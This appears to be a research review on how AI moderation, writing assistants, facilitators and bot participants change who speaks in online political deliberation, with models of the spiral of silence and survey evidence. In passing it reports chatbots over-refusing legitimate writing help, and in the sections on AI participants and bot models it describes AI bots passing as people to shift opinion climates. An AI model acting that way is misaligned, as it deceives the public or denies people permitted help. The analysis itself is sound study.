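# How AI moderation and AI participants change who speaks in public deliberation

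## Who speaks in online political discussion, and where AI enters

Public deliberation is discussion in which members of the public exchange reasons about a political question. It includes comment threads under news stories, citizens' assemblies and the formal consultations that governments hold before making a rule. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) draws on a long line of democratic theory which holds that collective decisions are legitimate when they result from reasoned exchange among free and equal citizens. Equality is hard to achieve even when anyone may speak. A town hall, for example, favours people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers, working parents and people speaking a second language. Discussions are usually judged by their deliberative quality, which is how far participants have an equal chance to speak, cover the relevant arguments, give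 reasons and stay respectful.

In online political discussions, AI now controls which comments stay visible, helps people write comments or declines to, facilitates some discussions and posts comments of its own. Whether it widens or narrows the range of people who speak depends partly on who was speaking before it was introduced.

### The starting point

Most people who follow political discussion online write little or nothing in it. People who read but never post are called lurkers, and the difference between the few who write most comments and the many who write few or none is called the participation gap. According to an old rule of thumb, 90% of users only read, 9% contribute now and then and 1% write most of what appears. Nobody has tested that rule rigorously, but actual counts show a similar imbalance. Pew Research Center (2019) found that 6% of American adults with public Twitter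 accounts wrote 73% of American adults' tweets that mentioned national politics.

In a much larger South Korean study, *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) analysed 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, the country's dominant news site, from 2008 to 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 14.99%. Politics was the most unequal of the six news categories. The gap was wider on more popular articles and grew as elections approached. Nearly all Koreans have good internet access, so lack of access explains little of the gap. The figures understate it because they leave out people who read the news but never commented. Zollo, Di Marco and Cinelli (2026) found the same concentration of activity in a small group of users on several platforms.

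The people who write also differ from the people who don't. Using US election surveys from 2020 and 2024, Törnberg (2025, *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*) found that the respondents who most favoured one party over the other posted most often about politics. Political posting fell overall between the two surveys, but its link with polarisation grew stronger, especially on Twitter/X. Twitter/X users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, but when Törnberg weighted them by how often they said they posted, Republicans had a modest majority. In a Reddit field experiment, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025, *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*) found that men and people with a strong interest in politics wrote more, though gender did not predict who stayed silent altogether.

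In a survey reported in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026), 86% of American adults said they read comments on social media at least sometimes. The researchers also showed about a million Facebook users posts from a racial justice organisation, some with no comments and others with two already in place. Two opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by roughly 43% compared with no comments. In a companion survey experiment, similar comments cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%. Readers may also mistake the visible comments for public opinion, an error that *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a paper on the gap between producing and consuming political content, attributes to scholars as well as citizens.

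Some people stay silent because they aren't interested. Others may do so because of a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech for fear of a penalty, or a spiral of silence, in which people who think their view is unpopular keep quiet and so make it seem even less popular. AI could affect either process.

### Four roles for AI

AI's oldest role is automated moderation, in which software removes, hides, ranks down or flags posts under a platform's rules. Platforms have used machine-learning tools for this since around 2016 (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*), so even the baseline figures above reflect some AI influence. The kind of AI and how much it decides alone have since changed. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, language models had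 already replaced half of human review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The company planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Meta (2026) says people will keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals after it disables an account.

AI can also affect what people submit, or whether they submit anything. An AI-assisted speaker is a person who uses AI to write or improve what they submit in their own name. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter about immigration may get a clearer letter than they could have written alone. But the chatbot may also refuse to help. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Enríquez and colleagues count help with putting a view into words among the main promises of AI for democracy, and this help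 could matter most to people who find writing hard. Refusals are difficult to study from platform data because platforms have no record of comments that people never wrote.

An AI facilitator runs a discussion, for example by managing turns, prompting speakers or summarising. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025) compared an AI facilitator with human facilitators in small groups. The AI sent fewer but much longer messages, and 68% of them addressed a particular member, often to point out that the group had not yet heard from that person. Human facilitators addressed a particular member in 25% of their messages, and almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did so.

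Finally, an AI participant posts opinions or arguments as a member of the discussion. It may disclose that it is an AI, like the bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), or it may pass for a person. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe a Russian network that targeted audiences in sub-Saharan Africa with AI-generated content presented as grassroots news. Roles can overlap, as when a facilitator starts suggesting arguments and so acts much like a participant.

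### How software judges a post

The traditional moderation tool is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. People mark thousands of posts as, say, hateful or acceptable, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match theirs. It then gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the post resembles the hateful ones. The software acts only on posts that score above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Kim and Noh used a classifier to measure hostility on Naver. It scored comments for civility and several types of abuse, and they discarded comments that scored below 0.5 on every measure. The classifier rated 60% of comments from the most active 1% of users as uncivil or hateful, compared with 39% among the least active two-fifths.

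A platform that removes every post scoring above 0.5 catches more abuse than it would with a threshold of 0.9, but it also removes more posts that broke no rule. These wrongly flagged posts, called false positives, are more common than a low error rate suggests, because most posts follow the rules. If 200 of 10,000 comments break the rules, a classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted comments will flag 180 comments correctly and 196 by mistake, so more than half of the comments it flags are permitted.

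Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can process and generate language (ECNL, 2025), offer another method. A moderator can give the model a written policy and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard model for this purpose. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, find it too strict and reword it without retraining the model. In the model's technical report, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that its own model can take a lot of time and computing power. A vaguely worded rule can also flag permitted posts, much as a low threshold does.

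Both methods work poorly when a post's meaning depends on context beyond its words. According to discussions reported in Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression*, AI does relatively well on nudity, which is visible in the image, and far worse where a judgement needs outside context. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the board that reviews Meta's decisions, warn that AI still has trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, all of which are very common in political comment.

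Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. That is a percentage of everything people posted, which runs to hundreds of billions of items. For every hundred billion, a rate of 0.1% would mean a hundred million mistaken removals. A person whose comment was deleted would want to know what share of removals were mistaken, which the figure does not show. Meta also says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Yet Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays complaints from Meta employees to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts they shouldn't. These accounts could both be true, because the average error rate can fall while the remaining errors are concentrated on one group of speakers.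 For public deliberation, that concentration may matter more than the average.

### Three outcomes, and a way to measure one of them

"More participation" can refer to at least three things: which people post at all and which groups they come from, how evenly the comments are divided among them, and which arguments are heard, whoever makes them.

Suppose ten residents join an online thread about closing a high street to cars. Five comment and five only read. The council then adds an AI participant that raises points nobody had made, such as deliveries and access for disabled drivers. Two of the five commenters stop posting because they think the bot has covered everything. The thread now includes more arguments, but only three residents are still commenting.

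Suppose the council had instead offered an AI writing assistant, and three of the silent residents had used it to post one comment each. More people would have spoken, but the comments would have been less evenly divided among the writers, since some would have written four and others one. If the assistant had given all three residents the same stock points, their comments might not have added a new argument.

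Researchers usually put a number on evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Line up the members from the quietest to the most talkative and plot the running share of comments against the running share of people. This is the Lorenz curve. If everyone wrote the same amount it would be a straight diagonal, and the more a few people dominate, the further it sags below that line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. For *n* members who write *x*₁ to *x*ₙ comments, with mean *m*, the same quantity is

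G = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all pairs *i*, *j*) / (2*n*²*m*),

where the sum counts each pair in both orders. A value of 0 means perfect equality, and values near 1 mean that one person writes almost everything.

In the high-street thread, the coefficient across all ten residents starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.7 after the bot drives two writers away. With the writing assistant it falls to about 0.4, so participation looks more equal. Among only the people who wrote something, however, the assistant raises it from 0 to about 0.24. Whether the assistant seems to make participation more or less equal therefore depends on whether lurkers are counted, and a study that uses only posted comments will usually miss them.

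The coefficient also does not measure the amount of participation. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) points out that ten people with one comment each and ten people with fifty each both score 0. Quite different distributions can have the same value, so Kim and Noh also report the Palma index, the ratio of comments from the most active 10% to comments from the least active 40%. In small groups the coefficient cannot reach 1 even if one person does all the talking (the maximum for four people is 0.75), so *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) uses a measure that adjusts for group size. Participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In the experiments of *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), people preferred discussions with an AI facilitator even though it did not significantly improve consensus.

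Evidence on AI's effects comes from several methods, each with different gaps. Theory explains why a filter or a bot might silence someone, but not how often it happens. Surveys can include people who held back, but researchers must rely on what those people report. An audit, which runs a set of test cases through a moderation system or a chatbot and counts its errors, can show whose words the system stops but not whether those people give up afterwards. Field experiments on live platforms show what people do next, though researchers usually have little control over the setting. Experiments in small groups allow more control, but the discussion is artificial and the participants are recruited. Documented cases of bots in real forums and consultations avoid that artificiality but usually lack a comparison group. Tests of particular designs, such as a cap on comments, give platforms the most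 direct guidance, though a design that works in one forum may fail in another.

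## Theory: why people keep silent, and how filters and bots could change that

Platforms have no record of the comments people decide not to write, so any claim about how AI affects this silence depends on an explanation of why people hold back. Legal scholars have mostly pointed to fear of punishment, and public opinion researchers to fear of other people. The two explanations lead to different predictions about moderation, and the second also suggests how bots could silence a majority without deleting any comments.

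### Fear of punishment, or fitting in

*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gives the standard legal account of chilling effects. In American free speech law, a chilling effect arises when a rule aimed at one kind of conduct deters people from something else they have a right to do. Speakers may not know exactly what the rule forbids. Even those who do can't be sure that a court will read it correctly, because "the entire legal process", Schauer wrote, "is surrounded by uncertainty". Cautious people therefore avoid some speech that the rule allows. The US Supreme Court had described the same behaviour in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It said that if critics of officials had to guarantee the truth of every claim, they would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

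Schauer considered this a branch of decision theory, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a comment has value *v* to its writer, a wrongful penalty would do the writer harm *c*, and the writer estimates the chance of that penalty at *p*. The writer posts only if *v* is greater than *p* × *c*. If *p* is 2%, the false-positive rate in the earlier classifier example, the writer stays silent when the harm is more than fifty times the value of the comment. Losing one comment is rarely that harmful, but losing an account with ten years of contacts might be. Because *p* is the writer's own estimate, a platform with an accurate filter and a reputation for random bans could deter as many people as a platform with a bad filter.

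This account supports clear rules, mild penalties for first mistakes, appeals that work and a high threshold for removal. Courts do something similar when they require more proof of fault. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about threatening messages had to show that the sender consciously disregarded a substantial risk of frightening the recipient, partly to reduce honest speakers' fear of breaking the law by accident. The same reasoning applies to platforms, though they are not governments, because Youn (2013) defines chill broadly enough to cover consequences that private parties impose, and speakers weigh those consequences the same way whoever imposes them.

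Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, agrees with Schauer about the uncertainty but not about how people respond to it. Most people don't know what the law says, let alone weigh the odds of a mistaken conviction, and research on legal deterrence has found effects that are "modest to negligible". People who feel unsure look at what others are doing. Penney's classic example is a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The movement was an optical illusion. People judging alone gave widely varying answers. In groups of three, their answers converged, and they kept to the group's answer when they later judged alone again.

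Penney argues that people who wonder whether they may say something similarly look for the norm and follow it. Sometimes they stay silent, but more often they say a safer, more conventional version of what they would have said. In a forum where contempt is the norm, they may say a nastier version. On Naver, where Kim and Noh found that the most active commenters were also the most hostile, a newcomer could easily conclude that hostility was how people there talked about politics.

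The two theories predict different effects when a platform changes its moderation. If the platform halves its false positives and tells everyone, Schauer's reasoning implies that people who had held back will post more, because the risk has fallen. On Penney's theory, little should change as long as the comments on display look the same. If the platform leaves its rules and penalties alone but ranks polite comments at the top, Schauer's reasoning implies that nobody has a reason to behave differently. Penney's theory implies that new comments will become politer and that some people with a blunter style will stop commenting.

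Both accounts suggest that a warning sent to one person will have a stronger effect than a page of rules. Penney ranks the effects as weakest for general laws, stronger for surveillance, and strongest for threats or orders directed at an individual, which are specific, quick and hard to ignore. He expects AI to make such personal enforcement more common. Automated moderation already has several of these features, since software can check every post and notify its writer within seconds.

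The disagreement also affects what researchers should measure. A count of comments before and after a rule change would detect the silence Schauer described. It could miss Penney's kind of chill, because the same people might write just as often but drop their more unusual arguments.

Sceptics such as the law professors Eric Posner and David Sklansky point out that Americans went on arguing about politics and sharing their lives online despite mass surveillance. Penney replies that people can keep talking and still say safer things. This is a fair answer, but it makes his theory hard to disprove, since silence, blandness and abuse can all be explained as conformity after the fact. A proper test would have to identify the norm first and then predict how people's behaviour will change. Some of the supporting psychology is also in doubt. Penney acknowledges that recent reviews question whether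 pictures of watching eyes, often used in this research, reliably change behaviour.

### The spiral of silence

Penney treats the spiral of silence, a much older theory than his own, as one form of conformity. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann developed it after noticing a puzzle in the West German election of 1965. According to AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence*, the two main parties stayed level in voting intentions while expectations about who would win swung sharply. Noelle-Neumann attributed this to shifts in the opinion climate, which is what people believe others think, based on the views they can see.

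Noelle-Neumann's 1974 article "The Spiral of Silence" describes a self-reinforcing process. People fear isolation, so they keep checking which views are gaining ground. Those who think their view is gaining speak up, and those who think it is losing become cautious. Their caution makes their view less visible, so the next person who checks sees a more lopsided climate. Nobody has to change their mind for this to happen. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) points out that the view that ends up dominant need not be the majority's, because a confident minority may be louder. Noelle-Neumann did allow for a "hard core" of people who go on speaking whatever the climate.

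In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people making this decision weigh their effect on the outcome, the reactions of others and the satisfaction of saying what they really think. One voice hardly affects the outcome in a large population, so people mainly weigh their reputation against the satisfaction of being honest. They differ in how much they care about each, so they need different amounts of visible support before they will speak honestly. Kuran also thought that people often go further than silence and profess a view they don't hold, which he called preference falsification. This distorts the opinion climate more than silence does, because it takes a voice from one side and adds one to the other.

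Kuran's tipping points make the order of comments important. Suppose ten residents oppose a new road. One will speak regardless of what others do, another will speak once one person has, another once two people have, and so on up to a resident who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if a filter wrongly deletes the first comment before anyone reads it, the resident waiting for one voice stays quiet, and so do the other eight, so a single false positive keeps all ten voices out of the discussion. A single bot comment against the road would lead the other nine to speak.

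### A toy model

Silence can also spread through the overall balance of comments. The model below is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Of 100 people, 60 hold view A and 40 hold view B. In each round, the fraction of a camp that speaks equals its share of the comments visible in the round before. If A starts with 60% of the comments, 36 of its 60 supporters speak (60%), along with 16 of B's 40 (40%). A now has 36 of 52 comments, or 69%. It has 77% a round later, then 84%, and heads towards 100%. If *s* is A's share, the rule is

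next *s* = 60*s* / (60*s* + 40(1 − *s*)).

The ratio of A comments to B comments grows by half in every round, because A has one and a half times as many supporters as B. Meanwhile, the number of people speaking rises from 52 to 60. A platform that tracked only the number of active commenters would see an improvement while B's arguments disappeared.

Adding *b* bots that always post B increases the bottom of the fraction by *b*, and A's share then settles at 1 − *b*/20 as long as there are fewer than 20 bots. With ten bots it settles at 50%. At that point 30 people speak for A, while 20 people and the ten bots speak for B, so readers see an even split in a population that prefers A by three to two. With 20 bots or more, A's share falls towards zero, and eventually only B's 40 supporters and the bots are left. At exactly 20 the fall is slow, and A still has 20% of the comments after ten rounds.

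The critical number of bots equals A's lead in supporters, which here is 60 minus 40, or 20, so a closer split requires fewer bots. In a population split 50–50 the lead is zero, and even one bot would eventually silence A's supporters, though A's share would take about 35 rounds to halve.

A biased filter can have the same effect as the bots. If there are no bots but a filter deletes a share *r* of A's posts and none of B's, each round multiplies the ratio of A to B comments by 1.5 × (1 − *r*), which is less than 1 once *r* exceeds one third. If the filter deletes 40% of A's posts, A drops below half of the visible comments after four rounds. Deleting a third of everyone's posts would not affect the ratio, so the damage comes from the difference in deletion rates between the camps. One third is a very high error rate, but if A had 51 supporters and B had 49, deleting 4% of A's posts would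 be enough to make A's share shrink each round.

These results depend on the assumptions that everyone sees every comment, mistakes the bots for people and responds in strict proportion to what they see. Without interference, the larger camp always wins, so the model leaves out Noelle-Neumann's loud minority. The most fragile assumption is that everyone's willingness to speak depends on the climate of opinion. If ten people in each camp always post, A's share without bots stops at 71% instead of approaching 100%, and 20 bots push it down to 37% instead of zero. A small hard core can keep a view in circulation, although about half of A's supporters still go quiet.

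### Simulated bots in a network

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, dropped the assumption that everyone sees everything. They built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many artificial people, called agents, follow the same simple rules. Cabrera and colleagues later reused the rules and set them out in full.

Each agent holds one of two opinions and never changes it. Each also has a fixed willingness to self-censor, which the program picks at random between 0 and 1, and a level of confidence that goes up and down. An agent speaks when its confidence is greater than its willingness to self-censor. In every round it looks at the neighbours in its network who are speaking and calculates the local opinion climate:

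*δ* = (supporters − opponents) / (supporters + opponents).

This runs from −1, when all of them disagree with the agent, to 1, when all of them agree, and it is 0 if every neighbour is silent. The agent adds *δ* to a running total *T*, which cannot fall below zero. A curve then converts the total into confidence between 0 and 1: *c* = 2 / (1 + *e*^(−*T*)) − 1. (Cabrera and colleagues print the formula without the final "− 1", but confidence could not stay in that range without it.)

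For example, an agent with a running total of 0.5 has a confidence of 0.24. If its willingness to self-censor is 0.3, it keeps quiet because its confidence is lower than that. If three of its four speaking neighbours agree with it, *δ* is 0.5, the total rises to 1 and confidence to 0.46, and the agent starts to speak. If three of the four disagree, its confidence drops to zero. Silent agents don't count towards anyone's climate, so when one goes quiet, its neighbours may go quiet too. The confidence curve flattens as the total grows, so confident agents are harder to shift than hesitant ones.

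Ross and colleagues found that these rules produce a consensus, and that the best-connected agent determined which consensus emerged in 60–70% of cases. When they added bots to a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2–4% of the network could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on where they sat and how densely the network was connected. If the camps are the same size, each should win about half the time without bots, so the bots' effect is the increase from about one in two to two in three.

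A bot's influence depends on its position in the network. In the original model, newcomers tend to link to accounts that already have many links, so a few hubs reach a large part of the population. A bot that becomes a hub is part of the local opinion climate of hundreds of agents rather than just a few. Cabrera and colleagues also note that the spiral of silence was stronger in more densely connected networks.

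In their own extension, Cabrera and colleagues divided 1,000 agents into communities with many links inside and fewer between them, keeping the overall density of links constant. More links between communities made one opinion more likely to go silent everywhere. When they split the network into more and smaller communities, a minority had more "safe spaces" where it kept speaking, though people outside those communities may never hear its arguments. Even then, when fewer than about 30% of agents held an opinion, almost none of them kept voicing it. The extension left out bots, so it does not show whether small communities would also resist manipulation.

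*Collective Dynamics of the Spiral of Silence* (Sohn and Geidner, 2016) used an earlier model to study how the size of people's personal networks affects the spiral. Its agents move around a flat surface and speak only to those nearby. *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019) simulates bots designed to lower the quality of the information that circulates, and found that targeting random users did more damage than targeting hubs. Central accounts had more power in the model by Ross and colleagues, but that model tracks which opinion people are willing to voice, not the quality of what they pass on, so the two results may not conflict. A platform that protected only its most-followed accounts might therefore limit manipulation of which opinions people voice but miss bots that spread low-quality information.

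The agents in these simulations are much simpler than people. In the model by Ross and colleagues, they cannot unfollow anyone, discount a repeated slogan or work out that a neighbour is a bot. People also seem less responsive than the agents. Cabrera and colleagues cite research in which what people saw online only slightly affected their estimate of what others thought. But the assumption that bots pass for people is more plausible now than in 2019, because language models can write varied and fluent comments.

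### How removing posts can bring people back

Removing permitted but abusive posts reduces speech, but it could also bring back people whom the abuse had silenced. *Fear and Free Speech* (2025) develops this argument from the *Counterman* case, in which a stranger sent hundreds of disturbing messages to a musician identified as C.W. and kept getting around her attempts to block him. She stopped walking alone, stopped going to public events and cancelled performances. The Supreme Court's majority explained why fear of prosecution might keep a speaker from saying lawful things, but it gave no similar account of C.W.'s silence.

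Courts usually weigh free speech against a different kind of interest, such as a person's reputation. In threat and stalking cases, speech is at stake on both sides, so a general preference for speech does not settle which side should win. The same is true of moderation, where a high threshold for removal protects people whose permitted comments might otherwise be taken down, but also leaves up more of the abuse that drives other people away. The argument is strongest for threats and stalking, the subject of *Fear and Free Speech*, whose author had worked on Colorado's side of the case. It is weaker for rudeness, which has always been part of political argument and which many people tolerate.

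Penney's theory helps explain why abuse can silence people so effectively. Legal deterrence usually fails because punishment is remote and uncertain, whereas a threat in someone's inbox is personal and immediate. If so, a general rule against threats might chill much less lawful speech than the threats themselves do. Penney also argues that a law against online harassment can encourage victims to speak by showing what society will not accept, even before anyone enforces it. A platform's rules might do the same if people see the platform applying them.

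Moderation can also protect people from being drowned out. Penney draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who describes flooding a discussion as a form of "reverse" censorship, and on Zeynep Tufekci's work on troll armies and bot networks. In the toy model, 20 bots eventually silence A. A filter that caught ten of them would let A recover to half of the comments, but only if some of its supporters were still speaking when filtering began. If A's share had already reached zero, it would stay there, because nobody would see any support for A. By this logic, removing bots early helps more than removing them after people have stopped speaking.

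Whether a filter adds speech overall depends on how many people it brings back and how many it drives away. In the earlier example, a classifier correctly flagged 180 comments that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 196 that did not. If the platform deleted them all, each correct deletion would have to bring back about 1.1 permitted comments to offset the wrongful ones. If each wrongful deletion also led its writer to withhold two more comments, the figure would rise to about 3.3. The real numbers have to come from field experiments on what targets of abuse do after a platform removes it.

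A filter can change who speaks without changing how many people speak. It might bring back a councillor who had left because of threats but drive off a teenager whose slang it misclassifies. It can also both help and harm the same person, if it blocks threats against them but also removes a comment in which they quote a threat to complain about it.

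## Surveys and survey experiments on self-silencing

In a survey experiment, researchers change something that respondents see, such as a privacy notice or the reported number of other people who speak up, and compare the answers. Most of these experiments have found small effects, and few researchers check what respondents later post.

### Being watched and being moderated

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, compared surveillance with moderation in an experiment published in 2022. She showed 540 Americans an online privacy policy and varied whether it mentioned cookies, which websites use to track visitors, or content moderation. Both provoked negative feelings, but only mentioning cookies made people hold back politically. Telling some participants that the measure served national security eased some of their fear but did not make them hold back less.

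The result is evidence against the idea that people hold back as soon as they learn that a site moderates comments. It is weaker evidence about how they would respond to a deletion or a ban. A line in a privacy policy isn't aimed at anyone in particular, so in Schauer's calculation both the chance of a penalty and the harm from it may have seemed close to zero. Platforms also combine moderation with monitoring, which Stoycheff separated, because software has to read every post to check it. Users who see this as surveillance might react as her participants did to the cookies.

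*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) measured more closely the effect of dataveillance, the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces. Over six weeks in 2023, 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each prompt a participant received had a 70% chance of being a version that drew attention to dataveillance. On abortion, for example, the ordinary article covered new bans in American states, while the dataveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how others might use the data. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the topic online.

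The same person was, on average, 0.17 points less comfortable sharing opinions after a dataveillance article than after an ordinary one. That is about half the gap between men and women, as women were 0.36 points less comfortable overall. The effect varied from person to person, and for most people it was probably between a fall of 0.50 points and a rise of 0.17. People also became less willing to search for information, which the researchers checked by asking them to paste in a link they had found. But participants who had received more dataveillance articles over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable sharing opinions than those who had received fewer. Most people received about 13, so there was little variation to compare.

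It is less clear that a feeling of being watched caused the drop. The dataveillance articles raised that feeling by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, a quarter as much as comfort fell. The articles also differed in other ways. A story about women deleting their apps shows other people being careful, and according to Penney's theory, readers might copy that caution whether or not they felt watched.

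### Who expects to hold back

An earlier paper by Penney, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), compared several kinds of threat in one survey. In March 2014, 1,212 American internet users read short hypothetical scenarios and predicted how they would react. The table shows the percentages who expected to speak or write less about certain topics, and who expected to be more careful about what they said. Two of the scenarios did not include the question about speaking or writing less.

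| Scenario | Less likely to speak or write | More careful about what they say |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a personal legal threat about something they posted | 75% | 81% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% |
| Seeing that a friend has received a legal notice | – | 76% |
| A vague law against cyberbullying | 39% | 69% |
| Surveillance by an internet company | – | 61% |

The order matches the ranking in Penney's later theory, which has personal threats at the top and general laws well below. In every scenario where Penney asked people whether they would be careful and whether they would speak less, more expected to be careful, and the gap was widest for the cyberbullying law. The friend's notice is relevant to moderation because a visible penalty for one person could make onlookers careful too.

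The personal threat is the scenario most like a platform's removal notice. In that scenario, 34% of respondents would challenge the notice if they thought it was mistaken, 36% would not and 30% didn't know. Most of those who would not, or weren't sure, gave the cost of a legal challenge as a reason. A platform's appeal form costs much less, so more people might use one.

Penney concludes that women and younger people are more easily chilled, but the associations are weak. The survey measured them with a statistic called gamma. Among pairs of respondents who differ in both gender and reluctance to speak, for example, gamma is the share of pairs that fit the pattern minus the share that go against it. For women's reluctance to speak after a personal legal threat, gamma was 0.19, which means that the woman was more reluctant in about 60% of such pairs. For age and government surveillance, it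 was −0.07, so the younger person was more reluctant in about 53.5% of pairs. Penney also concludes that younger people would be less likely to challenge a mistaken notice, but the sign of the reported association (−0.10) implies that older people would be less likely to do so.

Under the law against cyberbullying, the pattern reversed, and men expected to cut back on sharing their own content more than women did. Gamma was −0.14, which means that among pairs of a man and a woman who gave different answers, the man expected to cut back more in 57%. Penney suggests that the law might make women more willing to share, which would fit the argument that rules against abuse can add speech. But the result could be the same if women's plans didn't change and men planned to share less. Overall, 34% of respondents expected to share less under the law and 51% expected no change, so at most 15% expected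 to share more.

Festic and colleagues found no evidence that dataveillance affected women's willingness to share opinions more than men's, or that its effect varied by age or education. Their results and Penney's can both be right, because women in the Swiss study were less comfortable to begin with and the articles lowered everyone's comfort by similar amounts. A threat addressed to one person may also affect men and women differently even if a general reminder of surveillance does not. The two studies disagree more clearly on age, since older people were less comfortable in the Swiss study.

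Surveys that question people only once and vary nothing are weak evidence about causes. In an online survey of 548 UK residents about the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with harmful content, people who worried more about punishment also reported more silence. The researchers concluded that vague terms in the regulations, such as "legal but harmful", amplify self-censorship. But no respondent saw a clearer version of the law or had answered the same questions before it existed, so the survey could not show what effect the vagueness had. Worry might cause silence, or a cautious temperament might cause both. One question measured silence by asking whether the government's use of social media for politics made people more likely to stay silent, so the answers already included a claim about cause. The researchers also recruited through social media, including a Reddit forum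 on British politics, where the quietest people are hard to find. They could have tested their claim by randomly assigning respondents to read either a vague or a precise description of the rules.

*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) used a similar one-off design with a representative sample of 898 Swiss-German internet users, but described its results as associations. People who noticed dataveillance more in daily life reported holding back more. This link was not weaker among people who felt a strong need to communicate online, or who thought others expected it of them, although the researchers had expected it to be.

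### How strong the spiral of silence is

A 2018 meta-analysis by Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski combined 66 studies of the spiral of silence, with more than 27,000 participants. People were more willing to express an opinion when they thought others shared it, but the correlation was only 0.10. If a population were split evenly between friendly and hostile opinion climates, and half of all people spoke, a correlation of this size would mean that 55% spoke in the friendly climate and 45% in the hostile one.

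That is much weaker than the response in the toy model, where the fraction of a camp that spoke equalled its share of the visible comments. If the fraction instead rises from 45% when a camp has no visible comments to 55% when it has all of them, View A, with 60 supporters against 40, settles at about 61% of the comments rather than heading towards 100%. The spiral still exists, but it overstates View A's support by only about one percentage point. These figures are rough, because a correlation does not determine exactly how the fraction who speak changes with a camp's visible share, but they suggest that an ordinary climate of disagreement is unlikely to silence a whole camp.

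The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* reports that the meta-analysis found the largest silencing effect when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about obtrusive issues, meaning those they experience directly. The effect may therefore be weaker in comment threads among strangers than in conversations at home. Fear of the state can also matter more than fear of other users. In a survey of 484 Turkish X users by Oz and Yanik, summarised by Festic and colleagues, people who thought the government was watching were less willing to speak, while the perceived majority opinion made no difference.

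In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) found a larger gap in political subreddits, which are Reddit communities with their own rules and moderators. Existing posts do not show which opinions people keep to themselves, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to propose controversial topics with two opposing views on each. Active members checked that the topics suited their communities, and the researchers kept eleven, including abortion rights and military spending. Survey participants chose the view they agreed with and estimated how widely others in the subreddit shared it. They then imagined a post on the topic under which nobody had yet expressed that view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to express it from their main account.

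The final analysis covers 439 responses from 58 people in twelve subreddits. When participants did not think the majority agreed with them, they said they were likely to comment in 27.9% of cases. The researchers describe the other 72.1% as silence, although it includes responses at the midpoint, "neither likely nor unlikely". For views that participants thought the majority shared, the paper gives the likely-to-comment figure as 47.2% in one place and 52.8% in another. The two add up to 100%, so one is probably the share of cases in which participants were not likely to comment. The average rating was also lower for minority views (3.01) than for majority views (4.15).

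These averages also show that the 72.1% is based on few responses. The overall average rating of 3.87 is possible only if about a quarter of the responses, a little over a hundred, concerned minority views. That is about ten for each of the eleven topics, too few to say much about differences between topics.

Zhao and colleagues found that people were less willing to share minority opinions in subreddits whose moderators removed more posts. Removal rates ranged from 16.0% in r/conspiracy to 41.5% in r/changemyview. Where the removal rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between communities, willingness to share a minority view was about 0.27 points lower, while willingness to share a majority view was almost the same. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought stricter moderation would make dissenters feel safer. Strict moderation may deter dissent,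 but heated communities may both need more removals and be more frightening places to disagree. The data cannot separate these explanations with only twelve subreddits, and members may not know how much their moderators remove.

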